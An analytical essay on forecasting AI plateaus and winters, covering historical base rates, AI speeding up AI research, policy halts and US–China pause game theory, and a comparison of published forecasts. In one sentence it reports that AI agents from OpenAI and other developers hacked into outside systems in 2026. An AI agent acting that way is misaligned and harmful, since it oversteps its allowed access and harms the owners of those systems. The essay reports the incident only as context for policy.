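Deployment can plateau because users do not want more AI, because organisations are slow to adapt to it, or because suppliers are unable or unwilling to provide more. The cause affects how long the plateau is likely to last. A supplier can remove a usage limit overnight, while companies may need years to redesign jobs. If users have all the AI they want, only a new ability or a much lower price is likely to restart growth.

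| Cause | Plans of non-users | Use by existing users | Prices and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users don't want more | few plan to start | flat, even after a price cut | prices fall, capacity stands idle |
| Organisations adapt slowly | firms plan to start but miss their own targets | individuals do more, company results hardly change | few complaints about cost or access |
| Restricted supply | plans stay high | jumps when limits go | prices rise, suppliers ration access |

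On current evidence, lack of demand is found mostly among small firms. Of the North Carolina firms that didn't plan to use AI, 63% saw no application for it and only 7% cited expense. But another 22% cited a lack of knowledge, and a manager who doesn't know what AI can do may well say it has no application. If training or a demonstration changed many of those answers, the true cause would be slow adaptation rather than a lack of demand.

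The signs of slow adaptation are clearest inside firms that already use AI. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but the share reporting an effect on profit did not change. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in which 81% saw faster decisions and execution, but only 25% used AI to transform their operations. At some companies, staff worked faster and then waited for the same approvals as before. Both surveys rely on managers' self-reports and come from consultancies that sell advice on reorganisation, so hours worked and output per employee would be better evidence.

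A chip shortage or a suspended model can restrict supply, which customers experience as higher prices, slower service or caps on use. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Lifting a cap is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether restricted supply holds back use. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI lifted the message limits on text conversations for free accounts. Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then gained about 200 million weekly users in two months, after taking more than ten months to gain the previous 200 million. This growth is consistent with pent-up demand, but GPT-6 came out in early September, so a better model could also explain it. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by publishing how many free users had been reaching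 the old limit each week, because if few had, restricted supply was not what slowed ChatGPT's growth.

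## Checking whether past rates still apply

The 19% chance of a new AI winter within five years depends on the assumption of stationarity, that winters are as likely to begin now as in the 1970s and 1980s. A forecaster can check this by comparing the early and late parts of the record and asking whether the conditions that produced the winters still exist.

### Splitting the record

By the conventional dates, two AI winters began in the 25 non-winter years up to 1993, and none has begun in the 33 years since. The table applies the Jeffreys formula to each period.

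| Period | Onsets | Years at risk | Chance of an onset within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1993 | 2 | 25 | 37% |
| 1993–2026 | 0 | 33 | 7% |
| Whole record | 2 | 58 | 19% |

The gap could easily be luck, so it is not a strong reason to conclude that the rate has fallen and use the 7%. If the rate never changed, each onset had a 25 in 58 chance of falling in the first period, so both would fall there (25/58)², or 19%, of the time. (This matches the five-year forecast by coincidence.)

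With only two onsets, this test could never have given a clear answer. Two in the first period and none in the second is the most lopsided result possible, and it still falls well short of the usual 5% threshold. The result would reach that threshold only if no new winter began before about 2080.

The split, with both onsets in the first period, is still some evidence that the onset rate dropped. If the rate fell to a quarter of its old value in 1993, two onsets would both come in the first period 57% of the time, three times as often as under a constant rate. A forecaster who began with a 20% chance of such a drop would now put it at about 43%.

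All five setbacks in the wider count began before 1993, which would happen only 1.5% of the time under a constant rate. This seems to be stronger evidence that the rate has changed, but the calculation treats the five as independent, and three of them came close together. Historians may also be slower to list a small setback from 2005 than one from 1966.

### Money and chips

When one Pentagon agency paid for most American AI research, a policy change in Washington could do great damage. OpenAI's annualised revenue in late November 2026 was roughly 180 times all US federal funding for AI in 1988, or perhaps 65 times after adjusting for inflation, so no single agency could now start an AI winter by cutting its research budget.

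Revenue does not yet protect AI companies from a loss of investor confidence, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year, but their budgets still depend mainly on what investors expect. In that respect, the present looks more like the expert-systems boom, which ended in the second AI winter, than the years of Pentagon funding before the first.

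Those investors now include public shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If the price falls, the company keeps the money it has already raised, but raising more becomes expensive. So far, slower progress has not lowered the share price. When Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, the shares rose about 7%, although index funds had to buy them the same day.

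Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys the compute to build still better ones. If customers or local governments slow deployment, revenue and the compute it pays for grow more slowly, and so models improve more slowly too. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

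Dependence on Taiwan's advanced chips is a newer risk, because AI has relied heavily on them only since about 2012. The long quiet period since 1993 therefore includes at most 14 years in which a blockade of Taiwan could have caused an AI plateau, too few to show that the risk is small.

These changes push the onset rate in different directions. The risk from a single government funder has fallen, the risk from investors has probably grown, and the risk from chips is largely new. A rate of 3.4% could still be about right, but only if the changes happen to cancel out.

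### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI that improves itself would be a larger change. If AI research no longer depended on a growing supply of people and compute, the past would be a poor guide to how often progress slows.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements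 and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast progress is. Claude could lead the easiest quarter of the tasks while people remain the bottleneck on the rest. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

For speed, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes two years of progress possible in one. In August, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached it, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The evidence since then points the other way:

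- On 5 November, METR published its assessment, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
- On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
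- On 10 November, it told American regulators that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading.

Because the 10 November statement is partly a forecast, it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

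METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that share applies to the increase in pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the doubling applies only to "well specified tasks" and that METR's own staff disagreed about some of the findings.

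### How strong the loop would have to be

Faster progress doesn't by itself mean that AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this, which holds if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term to 1. The last term, 6.5, means a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. The middle term is the percentage by which research effort rises with each extra ECI point. For 0.065 points to raise research effort by another 1%, each point has to raise it by about 15%.

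Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. They base this on engineers at Anthropic, who said that Claude had made them four times as productive, and spread the gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. On that estimate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%. This feedback loop would have to be a little under twice as strong to sustain itself.

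Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which its models completed without help only 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. An AI system that had an 86% chance of completing each such task, and could not repair its own mistakes, would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time.

Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the same formula over the same 16 points implies that the loop must become roughly 4 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. All of these gains are self-reported, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

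METR's November report came after both estimates and suggests a stronger loop than Naam's. Part of AI progress comes from extra compute, so if AI nearly doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up algorithm research by even more. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 9% to rise as models improve. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

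### Why an acceleration could still end in a plateau

A loop that exceeds the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of the research process but not others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half the compute. If AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that step eventually needs no compute. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

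Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

If compute stops growing, better algorithms help only until *A* equals *T*. Capability then stalls at *T*², no matter how many AI researchers there are. The true relationship is probably less strict, but there is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. This may simply be because developers have had no reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute.

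A spurt also makes a plateau more likely because later progress is compared with a faster rate. If the pace of progress doubled in October 2025, a return to the old pace would leave growth at half the recent rate, which is the cut-off in many definitions. If the pace tripled, that return would clearly count as a slowdown, even though AI would be improving as fast as it did in 2024.

Anthropic thinks its trends are unlikely to flatten because no flattening is visible, according to The Decoder. That is weak evidence, since an S-curve looks exponential at first. thezvi highlights a better argument from METR's report, which found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding could justify a lower rate of plateau onset for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence over five years, because a bottleneck might appear only once AI has sped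 up everything around it.

### Three ways to adjust the rate

One option is to give recent years more weight. With a half-life of 20 years, a year at risk or an onset from 2006 counts half as much as one from today. The two winters then count as 0.42 onsets and the 58 years as 23.5, which gives a five-year probability of 16%. Half-lives of 10 and 40 years both give 17%.

This stability is misleading. As past winters receive less weight, the Jeffreys prior makes up more of the estimate, and with a half-life of 10 years nearly all of the exponent comes from the prior. Discounting also widens the 95% interval for the onset rate, which runs from 0.1% to 15% a year with a 20-year half-life, compared with 0.7% to 11% for the unweighted record. Discounting old data makes sense if conditions have changed gradually, but it discards evidence from a record that has little to begin with.

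**Letting the rate depend on conditions.** A forecaster can also write the onset rate as

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0\, e^{b\,x(t)}$$

where *x* is a measured condition, such as the share of AI spending that comes from investors, and *b* sets how strongly it affects the rate. This is the most direct response to the changes in funding and chip supply. But a common rule of thumb asks for about ten events for each condition in such a model, and AI has had two, so *b* has to come from judgement.

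Suppose, with invented numbers, that private funding halves the historical rate of 3.4% a year and that dependence on Taiwan adds 1 percentage point. The five-year probability is then 13%. If private funding instead doubles the historical rate, because investors panic together, the probability is 33%. Both assumptions are defensible. The forecaster also has to predict any condition the rate depends on, such as revenue in 2030.

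**Reserving probability for a break with the past.** The last remedy admits that the old process might stop applying altogether. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of such a break, a figure chosen for illustration. The chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. In the other 90.4% of futures, the historical estimate of 19% still holds, which contributes about 17 percentage points. If a break always prevented a plateau, the total would stay at 17%. If it always caused one, the total would be 27%. **The single figure of 19% becomes a range of about 17% to 27%.**

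The range widens quickly as breaks become more likely. If the chance of a break is 10% a year, the range runs from 11% to 52%, which is too wide for most decisions. To narrow it, the forecaster has to say what the break would do, and past data can't help with that.

Clancy (2024) faced a similar problem in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science is still worth having if it also makes engineered pandemics easier to cause. His model lets the annual risk jump at a future date, when biotechnology becomes advanced enough, and takes the size of the jump from a forecasting tournament. The forecasts of subject experts implied an annual risk of death 20 times as high, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high, as the forecasts of superforecasters, who are people with a strong record on short-term questions.

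For AI, the effect of a break depends on its cause. If the most likely cause is AI research that sustains itself, the forecast should be near the bottom of the range, at least until the acceleration reaches a limit. If the most likely cause is the loss of Taiwan's chips, the forecast should be near the top. A forecaster who has already added the Taiwan risk to the onset rate should leave it out of the reserve to avoid counting it twice.

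## Allowing for changing policy responses

Reserving probability for a break with the past allows for one large change. Policy responses can also change gradually and repeatedly, because companies and governments react to incidents, rivals and even published forecasts. A fixed yearly rate of halts does not account for these reactions.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past data can't predict the effects of a new policy, because the data show how people behaved under the old one. Once people understand the new policy, they behave differently, which changes the relationship the model was fitted to.

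His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. It seemed to offer governments a trade: accept more inflation and get more jobs. In Lucas's version, a seller who sees the price of their own product rise can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. They partly mistake general inflation for higher demand, and produce more. Output *y* therefore depends on the gap between actual inflation *π* and expected inflation *πᵉ*:

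$$y = y_{\text{normal}} + c\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

Suppose inflation has averaged 2%. A year at 5% surprises sellers, and output rises. If the government keeps inflation at 5% permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal. An economist with decades of data from the 2% period would have measured a reliable trade-off between inflation and output, but it would disappear when the government tried to use it.

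Lucas also examined a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if companies believed it was permanent. He calculated that a credit that companies expect to end soon could have several times that effect, because they hurry to buy before it ends. AI developers who expect a temporary ban on large training runs have a similar reason to start early, so announcing a ban could speed up AI development until the ban begins.

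The evidence for such shifts is mixed. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used annual data for Britain from 1857 and the United States from 1892. They found large changes in how wages behaved around 1914, when the gold standard ended, and in the late 1960s, when the post-war system of fixed exchange rates was breaking down. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little direct effect on the Phillips curve for about two years after American monetary policy changed in October 1979, though interest rates responded much more clearly. A new policy on AI halts might likewise change investors' behavior well before it changes developers' behavior.

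Lucas's remedy was to treat policy as a rule, such as "cut taxes when unemployment passes 6%", and to estimate how people behave under each rule. This works only if people know the rule. He saw no hope of forecasting how they would react to unannounced, improvised decisions. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, adds that modelling policymakers' choices can improve forecasts. For AI, that means asking what would make each company or government stop, as well as counting how often it has stopped.

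### Two trends behind one rate

As a made-up example, suppose two serious AI incidents happen each year, and each has a 2% chance of leading to a government halt. Halts then begin at a rate of 4% a year, and the chance of at least one within five years is 18%.

If the number of incidents changes, or the response to them does, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{halt within 5 years}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^5 N(t)\,q(t)\,dt\right)$$

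where *N* is the number of incidents a year and *q* is the chance that an incident leads to a halt. If incidents double every year and *q* stays at 2%, the integral is 0.04 × 31/ln 2, or 1.79. **The five-year chance rises from 18% to 83%.**

Now suppose that the chance of an incident causing a halt also halves every year, perhaps because the public gets used to incidents. The two trends cancel exactly, and the overall chance of a halt returns to 18%.

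| Years from now | Incidents a year | Chance that an incident causes a halt | Halts a year | Halts a year if the chance stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.06% | 0.04 | 1.28 |

The rate of halts can therefore stay stable while two strong trends offset each other, but only as long as both continue. If the response stopped weakening after two years, because one incident was bad enough to end the public's tolerance, the five-year chance would be 38%. No one could have predicted that change from the record of halts up to that point.

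Counting halts is also a slow way to tell whether the response is weakening. The chance of no halt in the first two years is 92% if it is weakening and 84% if it isn't, so two years without a halt would barely help distinguish the two cases. Forecasters would learn more by counting incidents and responses separately. They could include milder responses, such as the company pauses of 2026 that lasted days or weeks, because these are common enough to show a trend.

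Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. As an invented example, suppose a government halt would have a 40% chance if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points of published risk would prompt companies to adopt safeguards that lower the true chance by 5 points. Publishing 40% would then lower the chance to 20%, and publishing 20% would lower it to 30%. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is about 27%, the solution to *p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*. A high forecast could instead raise the chance of a halt if it persuaded governments that a halt was normal and expected.

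### How positions moved in 2026

Companies and governments changed their positions on halting AI several times in 2026. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The chance of a pause at Anthropic therefore now depends on how close its rivals are, which a count of past pauses doesn't measure.

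Over the summer, OpenAI and then other developers reported that their AI agents had hacked into outside systems. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to only the first unilaterally. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call to "pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta played down the danger.

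Anthropic's written policy was an imperfect guide to its behaviour. After weakening its pledge in February, the company still paused some training that summer and later postponed training its next model. A forecaster who relied only on the February text would probably have expected less caution.

The US government moved towards oversight without accepting a slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" its growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The accord could lower the chance of a binding halt if politicians accept the reviews as a substitute for regulation, or could raise it if a reviewer found something alarming.

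Trump's position on rules then shifted within weeks:

- In mid-September he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).
- In early November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, he said he didn't mind guardrails and would work on them with Democrats, as Financial Express reports. He still opposed any rule that would put the United States behind China.
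- On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).
- A day later he announced that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

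The November statements are compatible if Trump rejects rules from international bodies but would accept terms that bind China equally. If so, the US government is unlikely to impose a halt alone while he is in office, and the chance of a joint halt with China is low but no longer negligible.

The US and China had already agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence"), which China described as an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. At their November meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans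 must be involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

None of the terms announced by late November would stop anyone from training a model. The US also continued to compete with China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

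Pressure for a halt could grow in Congress. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. One member's call is weak evidence about what Congress will do. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost three years before the end of a five-year forecast made in December 2026, so forecasters shouldn't assume that his rule applies throughout.

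Policies can also slow AI unintentionally. Trump wants more data centres in the United States and announced penalties for companies that try to build them abroad, KJZZ reports, in the same month that American voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them. If companies can't build at home and are penalised for building abroad, compute growth could slow even though the president opposes any slowdown.

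### How long an agreed pause could last

A joint halt would last only while both countries preferred it to racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a leading country and a follower six months behind.

The follower improves through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

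$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. There is less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the lead suggests. In Gan's main example, a six-month lead gives a halted leader 12 months.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted its programme late in the pause would therefore have far more compute than one that did so at the beginning, and the leader would have less time to respond. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two.

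Inspections can deter cheating if the chance of being caught in time is high enough. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheat gets if the other country finds out in time and restarts. With inspections that would uncover a secret programme at a rate of *m* a month, and *w* months in which to catch it, cheating doesn't pay if

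$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \le 2.5$$

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Inspections cost each country an assumed 27*m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The agreement therefore needs *w* to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that **after 18.9 months**, and from then on, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

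Two changes to the agreement's terms would sustain the pause for longer. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the assumed risk of a catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and sustains the pause through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring sustains it through month 31.8. After month 31.8, the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies.

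Other assumptions matter at least as much:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Time to answer a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

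The main example assumes that a country can restart at once and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Gan presents the payoffs, costs and risks as illustrations, not estimates. The lead and the catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing the stakes can change the answer. Gan's own simulation produces catastrophe risks of 80% for a race and 2.3% for a full pause. With those risks, the threat to restart isn't credible at first, because racing would be too dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

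At the minimum level of inspection in this model, a secret programme has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile on average, but about two thirds of attempts would still succeed. Racing also remains possible even when cooperation is, so a pause might not last 18.9 months, and the figure is not a forecast of when one would end.

The mechanism is more useful to a plateau forecaster than the date. An agreed pause would probably become more fragile with age, because cheating gets faster as chips accumulate, whereas in a mixed group of halts the oldest are usually the hardest to end. If the pause ended at month 18.9, it would count as a plateau under a 12-month minimum but not under a 24-month one. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year US–China pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards to last that long.

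The delay to AI would be shorter than the pause. In Gan's example, a leader working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. If it pauses for 36 months at the start, it gets there in month 39.6, a delay of only 21.6 months, because it restarts with much more compute. A forecaster who assumed that progress would resume at its old rate would overstate the delay.

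### Simulating several rules

To include policy responses in a forecast, the forecaster can start by writing down what would make each actor begin a halt and what would make it end one. Public commitments are one source, and past behaviour is another. A simple set might be:

| Actor | Starts a halt | Ends it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | after an incident with its own model, if it can afford to lose time | when it has repaired its safeguards |
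| US government | after an incident that harms many people | when new rules are in place, or China is about to overtake |
| US and China together | when both accept inspections | on the agreed date, or when either prefers to race |

Forecasters then need to put numbers on each rule, and it is worth simulating several versions of it because nobody knows which one the actor will follow. The simulation works as it does for other shocks, except that the onset rate depends on what has already happened in each simulated future.

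The next table uses invented inputs and leaves out the short company halts. In the rows that mention incidents, they start at two a year and double annually. Government halts last a year on average and end at a constant rate, so 37% of them last at least 12 months. In the last row, the US government stops only if China does. This joint pause has a 2% chance of beginning each year and lasts 19 months, close to Gan's main result.

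| Rule for government halts | Any halt within five years | A halt of at least 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 4% a year | 18% | 7% |
| Incidents double, response weakens by half each year | 18% | 7% |
| Incidents double, response stops weakening after two years | 38% | 16% |
| Incidents double, response doesn't weaken | 83% | 48% |
| Only together with China | 10% | 10% |

The rule with the lowest chance of any halt gives a higher chance of a long halt than the constant rate does. A government that refuses to stop alone will stop less often, but an agreement that took years to negotiate is unlikely to end within weeks. The same news can therefore move forecasts of halts and plateaus in opposite directions.

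A forecaster who needs a single forecast can take a weighted average of the rules' results. Suppose the rule in which the response keeps weakening gets a weight of 40%, the one in which it stops weakening gets 20%, the one in which it never weakens gets 10%, and the joint rule gets 30%. The average is then 26% for any halt and 14% for one of at least 12 months. About a third of each figure comes from the rule in which the response never weakens, so a small change in that rule's weight changes the forecast a lot.

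It is better to publish the range of 10% to 83% and the weights along with the average. Readers can then substitute their own weights, and the forecaster can revise the published ones as the rules become clearer. For example, the joint rule would deserve more weight if the joint guardrails turned out to include inspections of data centres, and less if they covered only the exchange of test results.

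## Comparing and scoring published forecasts

Few people have published a probability for an AI plateau, and those who have were forecasting different events. The OECD's scenarios don't include probabilities.

Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. Grunewald was replying to William Eden, who expected a winter because he thought AI was unreliable, hardware was nearing its limits and profits would be thin. Grunewald thought earlier winters had come mainly from AI's failure to produce good results, and saw strong demand for current systems.

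The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, last updated in August 2026, also gives a 5% probability to a plateau over the next 36 months. It gives 50% to progress at roughly the recent pace and 45% to faster progress.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* stood at 24% in September 2025. A narrower market, *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat*, stood at 18% a month later. A market on whether any AI winter would happen by 2030 stood at 33% in September 2024, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

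The last figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

| Forecast | Event | Window | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | annual AI investment falls by at least half | by 2030 | March 2023 | 5% |
| appliedAI Institute | AI improves only marginally on today's best models | 36 months | August 2026 | 5% |
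| LEAP experts | panel members call progress "slow" | end of 2030 | mid-2025 | 28% |
| Manifold, any winter | an AI winter happens | by 2030 | September 2024 | 33% |
| Manifold, deliberate winter | people intentionally stop progress worldwide for at least 12 months | by end of 2030 | September 2025 | 24% |
| Manifold, winter after public alarm | polls show majorities see AI as a threat, and people then slow it deliberately | before 2030 | October 2025 | 18% |

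### Why an average would mean nothing

The figures from Grunewald, the appliedAI Institute, LEAP and the deliberate-winter market average 15.5%, but they cover different events, so the average isn't the probability of any event. Investment could halve while capability keeps growing, as it did in some branches of AI during the winters. The deliberate-winter market excludes unintended plateaus. It's also unclear what counts as deliberate, because Manifold's question creator said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might count if it was partly meant to slow technology.

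The definitions also treat slowdowns differently. If AI improved at half its recent rate for three years, that period would not clearly fit any of the appliedAI Institute's categories, since the improvement would be more than marginal but well below the recent pace.

The three Manifold prices, 33%, 24% and 18%, come from different dates. The 18% market also doesn't require a worldwide pause of 12 months, so its event could happen without the event in the 24% market happening. The fall in price may therefore not reflect stricter conditions, though it appears to.

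All the windows close by the end of 2030, so a plateau that began in 2031 would not count in any of them. That choice of closing date matters because Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects "a bit of an AI winter" around then if AI hasn't transformed the economy by the end of the decade. In remarks quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, he reasons that the largest training run cost perhaps $3–5 million in 2020 and that spending has since grown about 300-fold. Another 300-fold increase would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. He gives no probability for this winter.

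### Restating the forecasts for one definition

To compare these forecasts, a forecaster has to restate them for a single event. Take a plateau in which capability grows at less than half its recent rate for at least 12 months, starting between January 2027 and December 2030. If *E* is the event in the published forecast, then

$$P(\text{plateau}) = P(E)\,P(\text{plateau}\mid E) + P(\text{no } E)\,P(\text{plateau}\mid \text{no } E)$$

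Grunewald's 5% chance that investment halves covers about seven years. Spread evenly, that is 0.7% a year, or 2.8% over the four years from 2027 to 2030. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halving has a 70% chance of causing such a plateau, and that the chance of a plateau without a halving is 8%. The total chance of a plateau is then 0.028 × 0.7 + 0.972 × 0.08, or about 10%. Only 2 of those 10 percentage points come from Grunewald's forecast. Raising the 8% to 15% would bring the total to 17%. Grunewald also conceded in a comment that investment could halve without a true winter, which would lower the 70%.

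The deliberate-winter market's 24% covers just over five years, which converts to 19% over the four-year window. A deliberate stall is only one kind of plateau, so anyone who accepts the 19% must put the total probability of a plateau at least that high. If unintended causes independently have an 8% chance of producing a plateau, the total is 25%. However, the price may not reflect what traders believe. One trader who hoped for an AI winter was betting against it "as insurance".

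The appliedAI Institute's 5% chance that AI will be only marginally better after three years is the hardest forecast to restate. A plateau would have to start almost at once, say within six months, and then last about two and a half years. If plateaus end at a constant rate and last six years on average, as the two AI winters did, 66% of them last at least two and a half years. The 5% chance then implies that plateaus begin at a rate of about 16% a year, which gives a **41%** chance of a 12-month plateau starting in the four-year window.

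The institute probably meant the 5% as the chance that current methods have already reached their limit. If so, the figure applies once, not every year, and the institute has given no probability for a plateau that starts in 2028.

### How LEAP's vote share became a probability

Experts on the LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at that time as the best match for what had happened. On average, they expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid". When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in November 2025, it presented these percentages as the chances of slow and rapid progress.

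Critics objected that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. Likewise, two experts who both expect 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would give the same answer, even if one is 51% sure of that share and the other 99%.

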